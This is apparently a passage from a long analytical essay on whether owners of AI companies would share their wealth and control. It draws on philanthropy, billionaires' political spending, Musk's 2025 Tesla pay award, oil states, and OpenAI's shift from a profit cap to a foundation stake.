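Tax relief makes giving cheaper and changes how rich people give. Lin quotes Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, on the "double tax benefit" of donating shares. Suppose a founder owns $100 million of stock that cost nothing, and the tax rates are 35% on income and 20% on capital gains. Selling the stock would leave $80 million. Giving it away avoids the capital gains tax and can save up to $35 million of income tax, so the gift can cost the founder as little as $45 million. A founder who never meant to sell saves only the income tax.

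The Institute puts the public subsidy at up to 74 cents per dollar when estate tax is included. The donor still ends up at least 26 cents poorer for each dollar given, so tax relief alone can't explain why anyone gives. It better explains when and how donors give. Collins and colleagues found that wealthy donors put record sums into donor-advised funds just before a new law limited the value of some deductions. Private foundations also let donors take the deduction now and choose the charities later.

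The subsidy also means that other taxpayers fund part of each gift. The Institute estimates that the Treasury could lose as much as $272 billion if the 32 living billionaires gave the $367 billion they would need to meet the pledge. At that upper estimate, the donors would bear only about $95 billion of the cost but decide where all $367 billion went.

Reputation seems to affect what billionaires promise more than how much they give. Signers of the pledge are praised immediately but don't have to give anything until later, and about a quarter of them are known to have given less than $1 million over ten years, according to Fortune (2025). Some of them may be giving privately. Gates, Musk and Bezos have all given billions in stock without naming the recipients at first, which is an unlikely way to seek praise. The scandal around Gates changed where Buffett gave his money, but he still gave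 it away.

Public criticism hasn't moved Musk much either. Internazionale's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), a translation of an Economist article, reports that he regards his companies as his great contribution to humanity and has accused Scott of making the world worse with her gifts. He has also said it is very difficult to do real good by giving money away. Other donors have found it difficult too, but an owner who thinks this way can believe that keeping the money is the generous choice.

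Conviction best explains why the largest donors give. Feeney, Scott, Soros and Buffett gave far more than tax relief or good publicity required. They have little else in common, and nobody has found a way to predict which founders will give like them. Musk seems to have equally strong convictions, and they lead him to keep his shares.

Having heirs can lead billionaires to give less or more. Some parents keep a fortune together for their children, as Rockefeller partly did. Buffett thought great inherited wealth would do his children no good, so he put them in charge of giving it away. In *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates' Giving Pledge* (Fore, 2026), Katherine Lorenz, who works with the pledge's younger generation, says that billionaires' children are pressing their parents to give faster. ProPakistani notes that people who didn't found their fortunes often give more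 aggressively and with fewer conditions. That fits the finding by Cohn and colleagues that people who became rich during their own lives accept more inequality than people born to wealth. If the pattern holds for AI fortunes, the founders' children may be more willing to share than the founders, but they will inherit after the years when displaced workers need help most.

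## Would owners give up control as well as money?

Heirs who give money away faster than the founder did might still want to run the company. An owner who pays a tenth of an AI company's profits to the public every year still decides what the company builds and whether the payments continue. Handing over voting shares would give those decisions to other people.

Company law makes it easy to give money and keep control. Many founders hold special shares with ten votes each, while everyone else's shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction s of such a company, all in ten-vote shares, then

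founder's share of votes = 10s / (10s + 1 − s) = 10s / (1 + 9s)

A founder who owns 30% of a company in ten-vote shares has 81% of the votes if everyone else holds ordinary one-vote shares. Ten-vote shares usually become ordinary ones when the founder gives them away, but this founder could still give away almost 70% of the stake and keep a majority of the votes. The majority ends when the founder's stake falls to one eleventh of the company. Mark Zuckerberg is in roughly this position at Meta, with about 13% of the shares and about 61% of the votes. A founder with only ordinary shares loses a vote with every share given away.

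People who have bought everything they want can still want control. They may want it to pursue a goal, such as settling Mars, or to protect their fortune, since whoever runs a company can sideline its other owners.

Many people also like being the one who decides. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much. Each participant could choose a project or let a partner choose it, and stated the minimum effort the partner would have to promise before they would hand over the choice. At that level of effort, keeping the choice and giving it up were worth the same to the participant. The researchers then turned both situations into lotteries with the same odds and prizes but nothing to decide, and asked participants what each was worth. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched giving up the choice about 17% more, so they had been sacrificing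 about that much money to stay in charge. The sums were small and none of the participants ran a company, but an owner with the same preference would be reluctant to give up control even after money had stopped mattering.

### What very rich people do in politics

*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) found that rich people care a good deal whether a charity or a tax office takes their money. They wouldn't care much if they only wanted to be rid of money they didn't need. The study interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, worth about $14 million on average, and compared their answers with the general public's.

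| Policy | Wealthy people in favour | General public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The government must see that nobody goes without food, clothing or shelter | 43% | 68% |
| A minimum wage that keeps a full-time worker's family out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| Heavy taxes on the rich to redistribute wealth | 17% | 52% |
| Government jobs for people who can't find private ones | 8% | 53% |

They were also very active politically. About half had contacted a member of Congress or their staff in the previous six months, and a large minority of the contacts they described concerned their own economic interests. Page and Bartels (2013), in *The 1% aren’t like the rest of us*, call this a pilot study that needs repeating nationally. A person with $14 million is also much closer in wealth to a successful surgeon than to Zuckerberg.

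Billionaires seldom answer surveys, so for *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), Page, Seawright and Lacombe searched for every public statement and political act by the 100 richest Americans over ten years. According to Jacobin's *The Ultra-Rich Are Ultra-Conservative* (2019), 36% had hosted political fundraisers or bundled other people's donations, but 96% had said nothing in public about Social Security, the state pension. Most had given large amounts to advance conservative economic policies that the public dislikes, according to Common Dreams (2018).

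Fortune (2018) reports that the researchers suspect some billionaires keep quiet because their views are unpopular. The silence is weak evidence for this, because most people never make a public statement about pensions, and a software billionaire may have no opinion on them. The donations are better evidence, though a donor who supports a party for its foreign policy also supports its tax cuts in effect.

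A few billionaires seek office themselves. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2023) traced more than 2,000 people from the Forbes billionaires list and found that 11% had held or sought political office, though only 3.7% of the Americans had. In *Billionaire Politicians* they add that billionaires aim for influential posts. The rate is higher in autocracies than in democracies. Billionaires in autocracies may want a seat in parliament more to protect their businesses from officials who could seize them than to govern, so the 11% may include people seeking protection as well as those seeking power.

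Elon Musk now spends more on American elections than anyone else. *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times count of $474 million in donations by early November 2026, a record for a donor who wasn't a candidate. Later filings brought the total to $486 million by Bloomberg's count, quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), or $515 million according to 14ymedio's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026). Even the lower of these totals is more than his foundation gave away in 2025. The higher is about 0.06% of his wealth, so he could spend this much every two years for the rest of his life with little effect on his fortune.

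An owner who sincerely means to step back from power may not stay back for long. Musk said in May 2025 that he would do "a lot less" political spending because he had done enough, but he then spent almost 80% more than he had in 2024. According to 14ymedio, he said after the Democrats won the midterms that he felt foolish for spending so much and seeing little in return.

Musk backed Republicans in general, but other AI owners set up super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, specifically to influence AI policy. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that these groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's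 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that its backers hoped to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The two networks spent over $21 million on one Democratic primary in New York, for and against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner also campaigned on AI safety.

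AI owners therefore disagree about what the rules should be but agree that shaping them is worth paying for. Some of this spending is ordinary lobbying for profit, which is weak evidence that they want power. The election results are more encouraging for anyone who hopes to tax a windfall, because they show that voters can still defeat AI owners, at least while the sums are this small. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, apparently because their support had become embarrassing.

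### The Tesla pay package

Musk's 2025 pay deal at Tesla is the clearest case of a very rich person asking for votes and saying money wasn't the point. He owned about 13% of the company that summer, after selling tens of billions of dollars of shares in 2021 and 2022, partly to buy Twitter. In July he told investors he worried about having "so little control" that activist shareholders could oust him, according to Fortune (2025). He wanted about 25% of the votes and had said he might otherwise pursue AI and robotics elsewhere.

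Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025) sets out the terms on which Tesla's board offered Elon Musk 423.7 million shares, about 12% of the company. The award has 12 equal parts, and each requires Tesla to reach a certain market value and meet an operating target, such as delivering a million robots. The first part requires a value of $2 trillion, about twice what Tesla was then worth, and the last requires $8.5 trillion. Musk must also help plan his succession before he can earn the final two parts.

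He pays Tesla $334.09 for each share he receives, which was the share price on the day of the grant, so he profits only from any rise in the price since then. Tesla can deduct this payment from the award. In Meridian's worked example, he meets every target and ends up with 348 million shares worth about $915 billion.

Musk can vote the shares in each part of the award once he earns that part, but he won't fully own them until seven and a half or ten years after the grant. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in an interview included in the company's *Schedule 14A* (2025) that the deal was "more about the voting rights" than its monetary value. She said that Tesla would have considered giving him votes alone, but that a company can't create a special class of voting shares once it has gone public.

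Musk said the same on an earnings call in October. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Terrorists’ May Stand in the Way of Elon Musk’s Trillionaire Status* reports that he didn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" without at least a strong influence over it. Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025 with 77% of the votes, although the two main firms that advise investors had recommended against it. Musk could vote his own shares, roughly 15% of the total by then, but the other shareholders still backed him by more than two to one.

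The case shows that Musk valued control enough to risk a public fight over it, and Denholm thought there was a high probability that he would pull back from Tesla if he lost. It doesn't show that he was indifferent to the money, because nobody offered him control and money separately. He also wanted assurance that Tesla would pay him for past work under a 2018 award, which a Delaware judge had struck down and the state's supreme court later restored. He could have shown that he didn't care about the money by promising the profits from the new shares to charity while keeping the votes until he sold them.

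### Can a founder keep control for good reasons?

Investors who want quick profits could push an AI company to cut its safety work or drop a costly plan to help poor countries. A founder with enough votes can refuse. Larry Page and Sergey Brin made this argument for keeping most of the votes when they took Google public in 2004, saying they wanted to be free to think about the long term. Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic's founders have a special voting arrangement, and a nonprofit formally controls OpenAI.

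Some evidence supports this view, at least for young companies. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American companies that gave insiders extra votes with similar companies that didn't. Investors valued the founder-controlled companies more highly when they first sold shares, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. A founder's judgement seems to be worth most while the company is young, but founders often keep the extra votes for life. The study measures value to shareholders, though, and a founder could protect a mission well while disappointing investors.

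A founder who cares only about the mission should be willing to be removed for betraying it. Musk says he is. He told investors that they should still be able to fire him if he went "insane", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). If every share votes, opponents of an owner with 13% need 57% of the other shares to win. Against an owner with 25% they need 67%, which is harder but possible. Tesla has made it much harder for shareholders to sue. The shareholder whose lawsuit got the 2018 award struck down owned nine shares when he filed it. Under a rule that Tesla adopted in 2025, after moving its legal home to Texas, shareholders need 3% of the company to bring a similar case. A stake that size would have cost about $30 billion at the time of the new award.

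Founders can also protect a mission by handing control to someone else. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away Patagonia, a clothing company worth about $3 billion. The non-voting shares, 98% of the total, went to a nonprofit that spends the profits on the environment. The voting shares went to a trust set up to preserve the company's purpose. The family gave up the whole fortune but kept a good deal of influence, because it helps oversee the trust.

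### Does power make people share less?

Keeping control might make owners less generous. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder, François Pralong and John Antonakis tested this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They made some participants leaders who decided how much money they and their followers would receive. A leader could choose a payout that helped the group, or one that raised the leader's own pay but left the group with less in total. The researchers varied leaders' power by changing how many followers and options they had.

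In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders took more at the group's expense when they had more followers and when they had more options. In the second, with 240 participants and several rounds, people who scored as more honest on a test behaved better at first, but power made them behave worse over time too. The leaders who took the most had both a lot of power and naturally high testosterone.

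Opportunity may explain part of this. A leader with more people to take from, or an extra way of taking, can behave worse without becoming a worse person. That distinction makes no difference to the people affected, and an AI owner would have more opportunity than anyone in a laboratory. But the leaders in this experiment knew that the game would soon end and that they would face no lasting consequences from their followers.

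Related research has a mixed record. In a 2010 study, 42 people held confident or timid poses, and those in confident poses had more testosterone and took more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it in 2015 with 200 people. The confident group felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour didn't change. A small early experiment suggested that a dose of testosterone made people worse at reading others' emotions, but two trials with more than 600 men in total found no such effect. Bendahan and colleagues' hormone result deserves the same suspicion until someone repeats it on a larger scale. Their finding about power is more reliable, because it appeared in both of their studies and because they gave people real power over real money instead of asking them to imagine it.

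Power may affect people differently. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found that it made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves. Those who cared a great deal about being moral became, if anything, less selfish. If that holds for AI owners, power would widen the gap between the generous and the selfish, and the public would depend even more on which of them gained control.

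### Why rulers have given power away

Rich elites have sometimes given up control on a large scale. In the nineteenth century, the landowners and businessmen who ran Britain extended the vote to most working men, who then used it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites extended the vote to avoid a revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first big reform in 1832, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

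Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite couldn't just pay people off, because nobody would have believed the payments would last. Crowds can threaten a government only now and then, when a bad harvest or a foreign revolution brings them together, and once they go home the elite have no reason to keep paying.

A stripped-down version of their model shows how this works. Suppose the rich can afford to pay workers an amount T, and do so only in years when workers could revolt. Such years come with probability q, and workers value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. In a year of unrest, what workers can expect from a policy of payments is

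T + T × q × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = T × (1 + 9q)

Suppose the rich pay workers T = 10 in each year when unrest is possible, and a successful revolt is worth 50 to the workers. If unrest is possible every other year, the payments are worth 55, and workers will accept them. If it is possible only one year in ten, the payments are worth 19, and workers will revolt. The rich can prevent this by giving workers the vote. If voters can then secure even 6 every year, that is worth 60, which is more than they would gain by revolting.

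Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies, surprisingly, that people get lasting rights when their power is temporary. They use this to explain why Germany, where socialists were a constant threat, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

If everyone expects machines to make revolt impossible from next year, q is zero and a promise of payments is worth only this year's 10. Workers who understood this would insist on votes or ownership immediately, and owners who feared them would have to agree. From next year, the owners would not need to offer anything. Rudolf Laine's advice to lock in benevolence while people have leverage follows from the same arithmetic.

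British history fits the account fairly well. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the farm riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. Inequality fell after the 1870s and taxes rose. But there are other explanations. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that much of the elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians who had to please more people would spend less on favours and more on clean water and sewers. Another explanation is that governments had to raise mass armies. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), find that democracies imposed very high taxes on the rich mainly during and after the two world wars, when it seemed unfair that poor men should fight while rich men profited.

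These accounts disagree about which need mattered most, but in all of them the elite needed something from everyone else, whether peace, better cities or soldiers. Transformative AI might supply all three without the public's help.

### What oil states share, and with whom

Oil production needs few workers, so an oil state can get rich without a healthy, educated workforce. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) expect AI to put governments and companies everywhere in much the same position. They don't think this outcome is inevitable, and want to spread AI tools widely and strengthen democracy before people lose their economic value.

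Before oil, Kuwait's rulers depended on pearl merchants for taxes and loans, and the merchants demanded a say in government in return. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how oil revenue freed the rulers from this dependence. The merchants largely withdrew from politics in exchange for a share of the new wealth. The ruling family also shared the wealth with ordinary Kuwaitis, even though it no longer needed their taxes or labour.

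| | What people receive | Who is left out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Public services worth roughly $10,000 a person each year from the oil fund | People abroad, apart from aid | An elected parliament |
| Alaska | A cheque, $1,000 in 2025, and public services | New arrivals and some prisoners | An elected legislature and governor |
| Kuwait | State jobs, free schools and health care, subsidies | Foreign workers, who are most of the population, and about 100,000 stateless people | The emir, without a parliament since 2024 |
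| Equatorial Guinea | Roads and public buildings, but little health care or schooling | Most of the population | The president and his family |

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts the state's oil income into a fund worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or about $350,000 per resident. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year. Residents don't receive cheques, and they don't need an official's favour to benefit. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it struck oil in 1969, so voters controlled the money from the start.

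Alaska set up its fund in 1976 and has paid every eligible resident, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. The state first planned to pay people more for each year they had lived there, but the US Supreme Court struck that down. The dividend is popular and goes to almost every voter, yet it has proved less secure than it looked. In 2016 the governor halved it to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could set the amount as they liked. Under the original formula, the 2025 dividend would have been nearly four times as large. Much of the difference pays for public services in a state without an income tax, so Alaskans still benefit from that money.

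In Kuwait, most citizens with jobs work for the state. In January 2011, three days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, the emir announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) for every citizen and free basic food for more than a year. Officially, the gift marked 50 years of independence. The timing is what Acemoglu and Robinson's account would predict, though it may be a coincidence. Saudi Arabia announced far larger handouts a few weeks later.

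Kuwaitis' position has since become less secure. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and by the following May the government had stripped more than 37,000 people of their citizenship, according to the news agency AFP. Most were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage. A ruler who decides who is a citizen can take away a person's share without changing what citizens receive.

Equatorial Guinea comes closest to the outcome that Drago and Laine fear. Teodoro Obiang had ruled for 16 years when companies found large amounts of oil in 1995. The country became one of the richest in Africa for its size, yet a 2006 survey found 77% of its people below the national poverty line. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the government had spent only 2% to 3% of its budget on health and education in the years with available data, and about 80% on construction. French courts convicted the president's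 son, who is also his vice-president, of embezzling money that he spent on a Paris mansion and luxury cars.

Four cases can't prove much, but the order of events may matter. In Norway and Alaska, people could vote before the oil money arrived, while in Equatorial Guinea they had no real vote. Researchers who studied more countries disagree about whether oil itself harms democracy. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil exporters were less democratic than similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over more than a century and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. If Haber and Menaldo are right, established democracies have a good chance of surviving an AI windfall too.

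### How AI differs from oil

Norway can charge oil companies a 78% tax because they can't move the oil fields, whereas an AI company can move its software, its profits and perhaps its newest data centres. Norway's government also owned the oil from the beginning. Private shareholders own most AI companies, so a government that wanted a similar outcome would have to tax them or buy them out.

The owners of AI could need people even less than oil rulers do. Obiang has to pay soldiers and guards, who could turn on him, and many rulers have fallen when their troops refused to shoot. If AI could also do the work of soldiers and guards, that check on the owners' power would disappear. Oil states also rely on foreign engineers and customers, while a sufficiently automated economy might need neither.

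Other differences make AI more promising than oil. Several companies in several countries are competing to build AI, so a government can play them off against each other, which Equatoguineans cannot do with Obiang. Oil often harms other industries by pushing up wages and the exchange rate, but AI could make nearly every industry more productive. Oil also runs out, so Norway has to save for when it does, while AI owners could expect their income to keep growing and might find it easier to be generous.

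Kuwait also counts against the bleakest version of the argument. Its rulers have kept supporting citizens whose labour they don't need, whether from fear, habit or fellow feeling. They could afford this partly because citizens make up less than a third of the population. An AI windfall could be large enough to treat everyone as generously, but the owners would first have to see everyone as part of their own group.

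None of these governments has done so for people abroad. Norway is among the most generous countries and gives about 1% of its national income in foreign aid. If the world economy grew to 100 times its present size, nearly all the income went to the countries that host AI companies, and they gave the same share as Norway, the rest of the world would receive about as much as the whole world produces today. At the rate the United States gave in 2023, a little over 0.2%, the rest of the world would receive about a fifth of that.

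## OpenAI: from a profit cap to a foundation

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began by promising to share the gains from AI with everyone in the world, a promise no oil state has made. Its founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work better than people can. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so any surplus had to go to the mission.

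The founders' choice also gave the public a legal representative, because OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit everybody. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general acts for the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit.

### The 2019 profit cap

OpenAI's founders first expected donations to cover its costs, but they soon needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. A nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares, so in March 2019 the board created a subsidiary that could.

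OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor and employee could earn up to a negotiated maximum, and the nonprofit owned everything above it. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors and to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. If the company had made 100 times what it owed them, the nonprofit would have received 99% of the total.

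Investors and employees also signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own part of the company, and those who did couldn't vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes". It committed itself to the mission and treated the cap as one way of serving it, so the cap was not an unconditional promise.

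### How the cap came to an end

Fortune (2019) reported that investors after the first round would have different caps, and that Microsoft, which became OpenAI's most important backer, was not in that round. The post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles about every four years. If the first investors' cap had risen that fast, it would have reached 619 times their investment after ten years and 1,541 times after fifteen.

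The nonprofit's control also proved weaker than it looked. In November 2023 its board used its legal right to fire Sam Altman as chief executive, but nearly all the employees backed him and he returned within days. A group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders later told California's attorney general that the employees were protecting their own financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers called the claim outrageous and unsupported.

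OpenAI then decided to replace the whole arrangement. Its lawyers said that many potential investors had declined to put money in because the company didn't offer ordinary shares, and that others had invested only on condition that it changed its structure soon. Meanwhile, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI argued that if it couldn't keep up, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

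The cap may also have been about to limit the earliest investors' returns. Without dilution from later share sales, someone who invested when the company was worth $5 billion would have reached 100 times their investment by October 2025, when it was worth $500 billion.

### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI's first plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Jennings credits the decision to "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. OpenAI also mentions talks with civic leaders.

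OpenAI completed the deal on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission and the interests of people it affects. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and employees held the remaining 47%. They all now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

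The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how the foundation keeps control. Special Class N shares give it the sole right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

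That last rule doesn't cover money, so when the directors decide how much profit to pay out, or what to charge users in poor countries, they can weigh shareholders' interests against the mission. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI told investors that the mission always came first. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an analysis of the lawyers' letter, similarly objects that the plan kept the appearance of nonprofit control while weakening its substance.

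OpenAI loosened another limit in its dealings with Microsoft. In 2019 Microsoft was to be its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Under the 2025 deal, according to Fortune (2025), Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, until 2032.

The foundation kept control largely because two state attorneys general could object to the deal, a power they had because the founders set OpenAI up as a charity in 2015. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to check that the nonprofit was treated fairly, and Bonta agreed not to oppose the deal on the understanding that its financial terms were fair or reasonable. But they did not keep the profit cap, because both accepted that the nonprofit could exchange its claim on the excess profits for shares.

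### The cap and the stake compared

Suppose a first-round investor put in $1 billion and the stake grew to $50 billion. The 2019 terms capped the investor's return at $100 billion, so the investor would keep the full $50 billion and the nonprofit would get nothing. If the stake grew to $500 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would get $400 billion.

To compare this with a fixed stake, treat the same sums as a pot that the foundation and the investor split 26 to 74. The foundation gets $13 billion of the smaller pot and $130 billion of the larger one. If V is the size of the pot in billions of dollars, the cap is better for the foundation when

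V − 100 > 0.26 × V

that is, when V is above 100/0.74, or about $135 billion. The last column of the table supposes that the cap rose by 20% a year for ten years, as the 2023 reports suggest it might have.

| Size of the pot | Nonprofit's part under a cap of 100 times | Under a fixed 26% stake | Under a cap of 619 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion | $0 |
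| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion | $0 |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

Under the real terms, the nonprofit also held a capped stake, in return for assets it gave the company in 2019, so it would have received something even if the total payout was small. Lower caps for later investors would have helped it too. For example, with a cap of 20 times the investment, the nonprofit does better under the cap once a $1 billion investment has grown to about $27 billion.

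The difference becomes enormous in the kind of future Scott Alexander imagines. Suppose that all the caps together came to $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the company eventually made $100 trillion for its owners, about what the world now produces in a year. The nonprofit would get $99 trillion under the cap and $26 trillion with a 26% stake. The difference of $73 trillion is about $9,000 for every person alive today.

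The warrant should close some of that gap, since the foundation gets more shares the further the price rises above the threshold. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but gives no number. To match the 100-times cap on the $500 billion pot, the foundation would have to own 80% of the company. OpenAI also says the warrant positions the foundation to be the biggest long-term beneficiary of its success, but the foundation would need to gain only a little more than one percentage point to pass Microsoft, which holds 27%.

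The foundation must also wait until 2040 to get anything from the warrant, and will get something only if the share price has risen by an average of about 17% a year. Many people could lose their jobs before then.

### A broken promise or a sensible exchange?

The harshest criticism is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. It argues that the nonprofit had owned most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and was left with a 26% stake. Mowshowitz compares OpenAI to a mugger who demands all your money, then settles for half and calls it a recapitalization. But he accepts that the stake is probably worth much more than $130 billion, and that the earlier plan would have been far worse.

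OpenAI's defenders can reply that the nonprofit gave up a very uncertain claim. It would have been paid only after investors had received everything due to them, from profits that the company might never make. OpenAI had told investors that it had no obligation to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. The foundation now has shares it can eventually sell, and it gains from moderate success as well as from a windfall.

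The example gives a rough way to weigh the two views. Say that the pot will be either $50 billion or $500 billion, and that p is the chance of the larger one. On average, the nonprofit gets 400p under the cap and 13 + 117p with the stake, in billions of dollars. These are equal when

p = 13/283 = 4.6%

So if there is more than about a one in 22 chance of the larger pot, the cap is worth more.

But OpenAI argues that the cap made great success less likely by driving investors away. Suppose that with ordinary shares the company has a 20% chance of the larger pot. The stake is then worth $36.4 billion on average, and under the cap it would be worth the same if the chance were 9.1%. So the exchange was worthwhile only if the cap would have cut OpenAI's chances by more than half. The cap clearly did some damage, since investors rejected it. But OpenAI raised billions from Microsoft and built ChatGPT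 under the cap, so an effect that large seems doubtful.

This calculation assumes that the cap would have stayed at 100 times. If it had risen by 20% a year for ten years, the nonprofit would have got nothing from either pot, and the exchange would look like a good deal for the nonprofit. But OpenAI would then have begun to abandon its promise years before it announced the end of the cap.

Both readings contain a good deal of truth, because the exchange made a moderate gift much more likely but greatly reduced what OpenAI would give in a windfall. The result is discouraging as a test of voluntary sharing, since the promise was most valuable in a windfall and OpenAI gave it up before one arrived. The investors who wanted the change had money that OpenAI needed, while the intended beneficiaries had no leverage except through the two attorneys general.

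### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk challenged the change in court. He had co-founded and helped fund OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust (Fortune, 2026).

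In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. Musk promised to appeal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*.

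Musk was an awkward representative of the public, since he stood to gain if OpenAI failed. He had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, which OpenAI dismissed as a sham. California had also refused to let him sue on the state's behalf. Still, he was an early donor with practically unlimited money for lawyers, and even he didn't get a ruling on the main question. Most people whom OpenAI promised to benefit could never bring such a case, so they depend on state officials to enforce the promise.

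### Who decides at the foundation?

The foundation's board is almost the same as the company's. When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman, who runs the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year.

This matters most when the two organisations' interests conflict. If the company wanted to put all its profits into data centres and the foundation wanted cash for its grants, mostly the same people would be deciding for both. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman in 2023 counts against "never", but his quick return supports Weissman's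 larger point. Experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also saw many ways the company could end up making the decisions.

California did get some safeguards. Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management. Directors who sit on both the company's and the foundation's boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The foundation's board has the final say if the foundation and the company disagree about what staff and technology the foundation needs.

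The foundation's board may also give up its Class N shares, and its control with them. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for those shares. The state can use that time to go to court, but the agreement doesn't give it a veto.

### What the foundation has given so far

The foundation became rich in about two months. It began 2025 with about $14 million, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to more shares worth about $26.8 billion, giving it more assets than Harvard or the Gates Foundation.

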